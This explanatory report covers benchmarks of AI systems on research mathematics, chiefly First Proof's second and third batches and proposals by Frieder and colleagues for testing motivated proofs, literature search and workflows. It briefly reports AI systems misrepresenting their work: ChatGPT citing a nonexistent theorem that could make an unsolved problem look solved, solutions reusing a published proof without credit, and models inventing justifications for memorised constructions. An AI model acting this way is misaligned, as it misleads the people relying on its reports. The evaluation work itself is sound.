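The next test, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), was much stricter. Its problems had unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to show their problems to an AI system unless the service kept no data, and not to work for AI companies while the project ran. They also wrote down in advance what was new about their proof and how hard they thought the problem was. Another expert then checked each proof.

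In April the contributors tried the candidate problems on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none of the ten that went into the test. The organisers dropped two other candidates because their solutions followed quickly from published results.

First Proof ran the AI systems itself on rented computers. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help, and it could use only publicly available models. Four took part:

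- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, from OpenAI, received one prompt per problem.
- ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but also consulted Google and Anthropic models.
- The UCLA Moonshot Harness also used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.
- Momus, a harness from Princeton, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

They produced 39 solutions, because server errors at OpenAI prevented ProofCouncil from submitting one for problem 6. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names. Thirty referees then met at Harvard for two days, and two or three of them read each solution. They mainly judged correctness but also commented on novelty, writing and citations.

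An editorial board combined the referees' reports into one of four verdicts. "Essentially flawless" meant that any objections were about style. A solution with a mathematical error needed only "minor revisions" if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without a second review. "Major revisions" meant that the fix would take significant work, and the board rejected solutions with no clear way forward. The top two verdicts counted as passes.

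| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

At least one system received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. Momus's team reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of its run, so its score may understate its ability.

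Even with these rules, accounts of the winning score differ. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives ProofCouncil six correct solutions, which matches the verdicts. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives it "six or seven" because some answers were close to the pass mark. In October, First Proof implied a score of seven. It may have been allowing for problem 6, which Abouzaid and colleagues thought ProofCouncil could plausibly have solved because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it on its own.

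### Differences that the pass rate hides

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received passing grades on the same five problems, but the harness cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT on its own did not. Its attempt at problem 4, which no system solved, cost $951.

A test that required a complete answer to problem 3 would have failed everyone, including the people who posed it. Suppose several people own a company, and each attends a meeting with probability *p*, independently of the others. For which *p* is there always at least a probability *p* that the people present own at least a share *p* of the company? With three equal owners and *p* = 0.4, at least two must attend to make up a 0.4 share. The probability of this is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so *p* = 0.4 does not meet the condition.

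The authors had proved only that every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works, though they suspected that the true limit was 1/3. ProofCouncil proved that 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on work, as do 2/6, 2/7, 2/8 and so on. It also showed that every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2 fails. The referees judged part of this result new and asked for minor revisions. But ProofCouncil missed the main idea of the human proof, a link to a decades-old conjecture about sums of numbers.

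The passing solutions to problem 2 relied heavily on a published article. A paper Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half-twist and joined at the ends. In a 2025 article, Richard Schwartz proved that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he posed a version in which the band consists of triangles that can stretch and shrink. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Two of them reused his labels without citing him, and ChatGPT cited the article but did not say how closely its solution followed his proof.

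Schwartz had written beforehand that the problem might take years for someone who did not know his proof, but that a good graduate student who knew it could finish fairly quickly. The three passing solutions are therefore evidence of skill in adapting a known proof, which is useful in research but much less impressive than finding the original. All three were judged to need only minor revisions because the rules did not allow a lower verdict for poor citations. Across the test, referees found missing or incorrect references in at least 11 of the 17 passing solutions.

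ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5, on random changes in a quantity over space and time, was more original. The human authors had needed four to five weeks. ProofCouncil used a different approach and proved a stronger intermediate result, for $313.

Some failures were also more misleading than others. Neither system solved problem 4. ChatGPT cited a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. That paper contains no such theorem, but the citation could have misled a reader into thinking the problem was solved. ProofCouncil made some progress and clearly stated that it had not proved the result.

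The time people had spent on a problem did not predict whether the systems could solve it. Problem 6 took its two authors four to five months of serious work, and ChatGPT solved it for $11. Problem 4 took its author about two weeks, working on it a third of the time. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from existing literature but were not necessarily harder.

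### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems in early October 2026 on problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution, so a correct but badly cited proof no longer had to receive a single overall verdict. Correctness marks ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

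| System | Main models | Web search | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36, so each of ProofCouncil's two extra solutions cost more than $900. ProofCouncil also cited earlier work adequately in 7 of its 10 solutions, compared with 4 for Astra. Another harness, MerLean, also used Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone.

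The negative marks were meant to discourage wrong answers. A problem left blank earned zero, and Siege, Anthropic's entry, left five blank. A simple count places Siege below MerLean, but a mathematician using it would have had only five proofs to check, three of which were correct.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000, and all its solutions had major errors. Reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concluded that open-weight models lagged much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured across general benchmarks. One entrant is limited evidence, especially since Humanize lacked web search, which the three highest-scoring systems had. Running Kimi K3 inside ProofCouncil would help separate the model's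 weaknesses from the harness's.

### Limits of First Proof

Ten problems are too few to measure progress precisely. ProofCouncil's rise from 6 to 9 correct solutions is less than two standard errors, and the two scores come from different problems marked under different rules.

The verdicts also involve judgment. Referees debated whether ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 in the second batch deserved rejection or major revisions. On problem 7, they agreed that the UCLA solution was too badly written to publish, but it passed because its arguments were correct.

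Experts have to grade every new system, and a set of problems is new only the first time it is used. *Continual Graph Memory* describes a later test of another harness, Ansatz, on the third batch's ten problems. A language model compared Ansatz's results with the published answers but did not review the proofs, so these marks are not equivalent to the referees'.

First Proof's problems are also more manageable than much of research. Each has a short proof that somebody has already found, whereas a mathematician facing an open question doesn't know whether a proof exists. Four of the ten problems in the second batch also stated the conclusion to prove. This helps considerably, because on two of the other six Momus spent its effort trying to prove the wrong answer.

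Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems. They left this work out because they had no concrete proposal for testing it.

### Other kinds of mathematical work

In 2024 Frieder and colleagues listed several kinds of question that most tests omitted:

- Questions about a proof, such as whether it constructs the object it claims exists, or whether a more elementary proof is possible.
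- Requests for an explanation, an example or a counterexample.
- Searches for a definition, a theorem or earlier work on a problem.
- Requests to check, complete or repair a proof.
- Translation between ordinary and formal mathematics.

First Proof covers some of this indirectly. Problem 7 in the second batch asked whether a certain space could always shrink to a point. Its authors had spent two to three hours trying to prove a related claim, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four AI systems also found a counterexample, but the test did not measure how a system decides when to stop looking for a proof.

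Literature search needs its own tests. Frieder and colleagues describe a mathematician who counts the solutions to a problem in small cases and gets 1, 4, 44. An online encyclopedia of integer sequences lists many sequences that contain these numbers, including some from path counting and number theory. The mathematician then has to work out which, if any, relates to the problem. The search is harder for most mathematical objects, because two papers can describe the same object in different terms.

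Frieder and colleagues suggest using citations in published papers as test material. A tester could remove a citation from a proof and ask the model to find the missing source. The grader would have to allow for other suitable papers that the author had not cited. Problem 3 from First Proof would also make a good search question, because the model would have a specific conjecture to find, the one that ProofCouncil missed.

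Frieder and colleagues also want data on workflows, the sequences of steps that mathematicians repeat across many problems. One of their examples is a standard way to limit how fast the solution of a differential equation can grow. In a simple case, the equation is *u*′ = *u* − *u*³, where *u*′ is the rate at which *u* changes:

1. Choose a helpful quantity, here *E* = *u*².
2. Find its rate of change, *E*′ = 2*uu*′ = 2*u*² − 2*u*⁴.
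3. Drop the last term, which is never positive, to get *E*′ ≤ 2*E*.
4. Apply a standard result, Gronwall's inequality, to conclude that *E* is never more than *e*²ᵗ times its starting value after time *t*.

A test could ask for any of these steps on its own. The choice of *E* has more than one right answer, since *u*⁴ also works, but a computer algebra program could help check whether a proposed choice leads to a suitable inequality. Long workflows are much harder to turn into tests. Frieder and colleagues list eight steps for one construction in advanced topology, with many options, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

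### Motivated proofs

A proof can be correct and still leave the reader wondering how anyone thought of it. In 1949 George Pólya introduced the idea of a motivated proof, which explains where each step comes from.

Frieder and colleagues give an example from algebra that also works for matrices. Suppose *x* is a square matrix with *x*³ = 0, and let 1 stand for the identity matrix. The task is to show that 1 + *x* has an inverse. An unmotivated proof just gives the inverse as 1 − *x* + *x*² and checks that (1 + *x*)(1 − *x* + *x*²) = 1 + *x*³ = 1.

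A motivated proof starts by asking what the inverse could look like. The only ingredients available are 1 and *x*, and all powers from *x*³ onwards are zero, so a natural candidate is *a* + *bx* + *cx*². Multiplying this by 1 + *x* gives

*a* + (*a* + *b*)*x* + (*b* + *c*)*x*²

This equals 1 if *a* = 1, *a* + *b* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 0, so *b* = −1 and *c* = 1. The reader now knows how to find the inverse and can use the same method when *x*⁴ or *x*⁵ is zero.

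Frieder and colleagues argue that tests should reward such proofs because readers learn more from them. They also suspect that a model that can write such proofs would depend less on memorized ones and do better on new problems, but they did not test this.

They did try two then-current models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, on five elementary results. The models' proofs often only appeared to be motivated. In one, o1-preview introduced the crucial idea with "An important question arises" and didn't explain it. Llama sometimes made false deductions but still arrived at the standard construction, which suggests that it had memorized the construction and made up a reason for it.

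The researchers then asked both models to judge whether proofs were motivated, first one at a time and then in pairs of one motivated and one unmotivated proof.

| Judge | Motivated proofs recognized | Unmotivated proofs recognized | Correct choice in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 24 of 24 | 28 of 30 | 43 of 48 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 22 of 24 | 11 of 30 | 37 of 48 |

Llama classified most unmotivated proofs as motivated, perhaps because many of them were long and chatty. It did better when it could compare two proofs. These figures come from repeated questions about the same five results, so they show only that the idea is worth a larger study. Current models might do much better. Even a good judge could assess only whether the explanation makes sense to a reader, not whether the model had really found the proof that way.

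### Working with a person

Most tests give a model one question and grade one reply. A mathematician working with a model usually asks follow-up questions, points out mistakes and changes direction.

Frieder and colleagues name CheckMate as one of the few exceptions. In this study, Katherine Collins and colleagues had people, from undergraduates to mathematics professors, use three language models as assistants while proving undergraduate-level theorems. The participants rated the replies for mathematical correctness and helpfulness. The two ratings usually rose together but sometimes differed clearly, since a correct reply can be useless to someone who already knows the fact it states, and a flawed reply can still contain the idea a person needs.

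The models in CheckMate, including GPT-4, are now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. It also measures whether people feel helped, which may differ from whether they solve more problems. An experiment could measure problem-solving directly by randomly assigning mathematicians different assistants and comparing the results. Frieder and colleagues propose something similar for formal proofs, with assistants built into the software people already use to write them.

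### Datasheets for mathematical datasets

Users of a test need to know what it covers before they can interpret a score. Machine learning researchers already have a general questionnaire for this purpose, called *datasheets for datasets*. Frieder and colleagues want the makers of mathematical datasets to answer additional questions, including:

- Does the dataset contain only finished results, or also the steps that led to them?
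- Does it focus on proofs, workflows, heuristics or something else?
- Are the proofs motivated, and who confirmed this?
- How difficult are the problems, is the difficulty due to abstraction or to complex proofs, and who decided?
- Which areas of mathematics does it cover?
- For ordinary mathematics, how detailed are the proofs, which items did someone check for correctness, how, and how many people did so?
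- For formal mathematics, which proof assistant, version and libraries does it use?

Answering some of these questions would have exposed weaknesses discussed earlier. A datasheet for a benchmark of olympiad problems, for instance, would have to state that their difficulty comes from ingenuity rather than abstraction. But makers can report only what they know. Epoch AI published an estimate of FrontierMath's error rate when the benchmark launched, and it was far too low. The additional questions also cover the contents of a dataset but not how graders will mark a model's answers, so makers would need to explain the marking separately.

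### Is open-ended work too subjective to score?

Explanations and conjectures have no answer key, and human graders often disagree about qualities such as originality, so a test of such work could measure the graders' tastes. This objection is serious, but it applies much more to some tasks than others. A program can check many counterexamples, and a literature search can be graded on whether it finds a known target. An expert can check whether a repaired proof is correct, as First Proof's referees did with complete proofs.

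*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested whether model judges could assess the quality of formal proofs that Lean had already accepted as correct. The judges scored the code on five qualities, including clarity and good use of the existing library. The test used 218 contributions to Mathlib that human reviewers had sent back for revision and later accepted. Six judges scored the accepted version higher than the original in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

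As with marks for proofs, averaging over many problems can make up for an unreliable judge. Suppose system A writes the better explanation for 70% of problems. A judge that is right 80% of the time would pick A in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, of cases. Over 400 problems the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so A's lead would be clear. This works only if the judge's mistakes do not favour one system, as they could if it scored long answers more highly. Caldwell's comparison may also be easier than most, because it pairs finished work with its own earlier draft.

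The objection is strongest for new conjectures, definitions and theories. A program can check that a conjecture is not already in a database and has no small counterexamples, but a program could also generate thousands of conjectures that pass both checks and interest nobody. Experts can say which ones look promising, though the value of a new idea often depends on what other mathematicians later do with it. Their work can take years, and by then the model that proposed the idea will be out of date.
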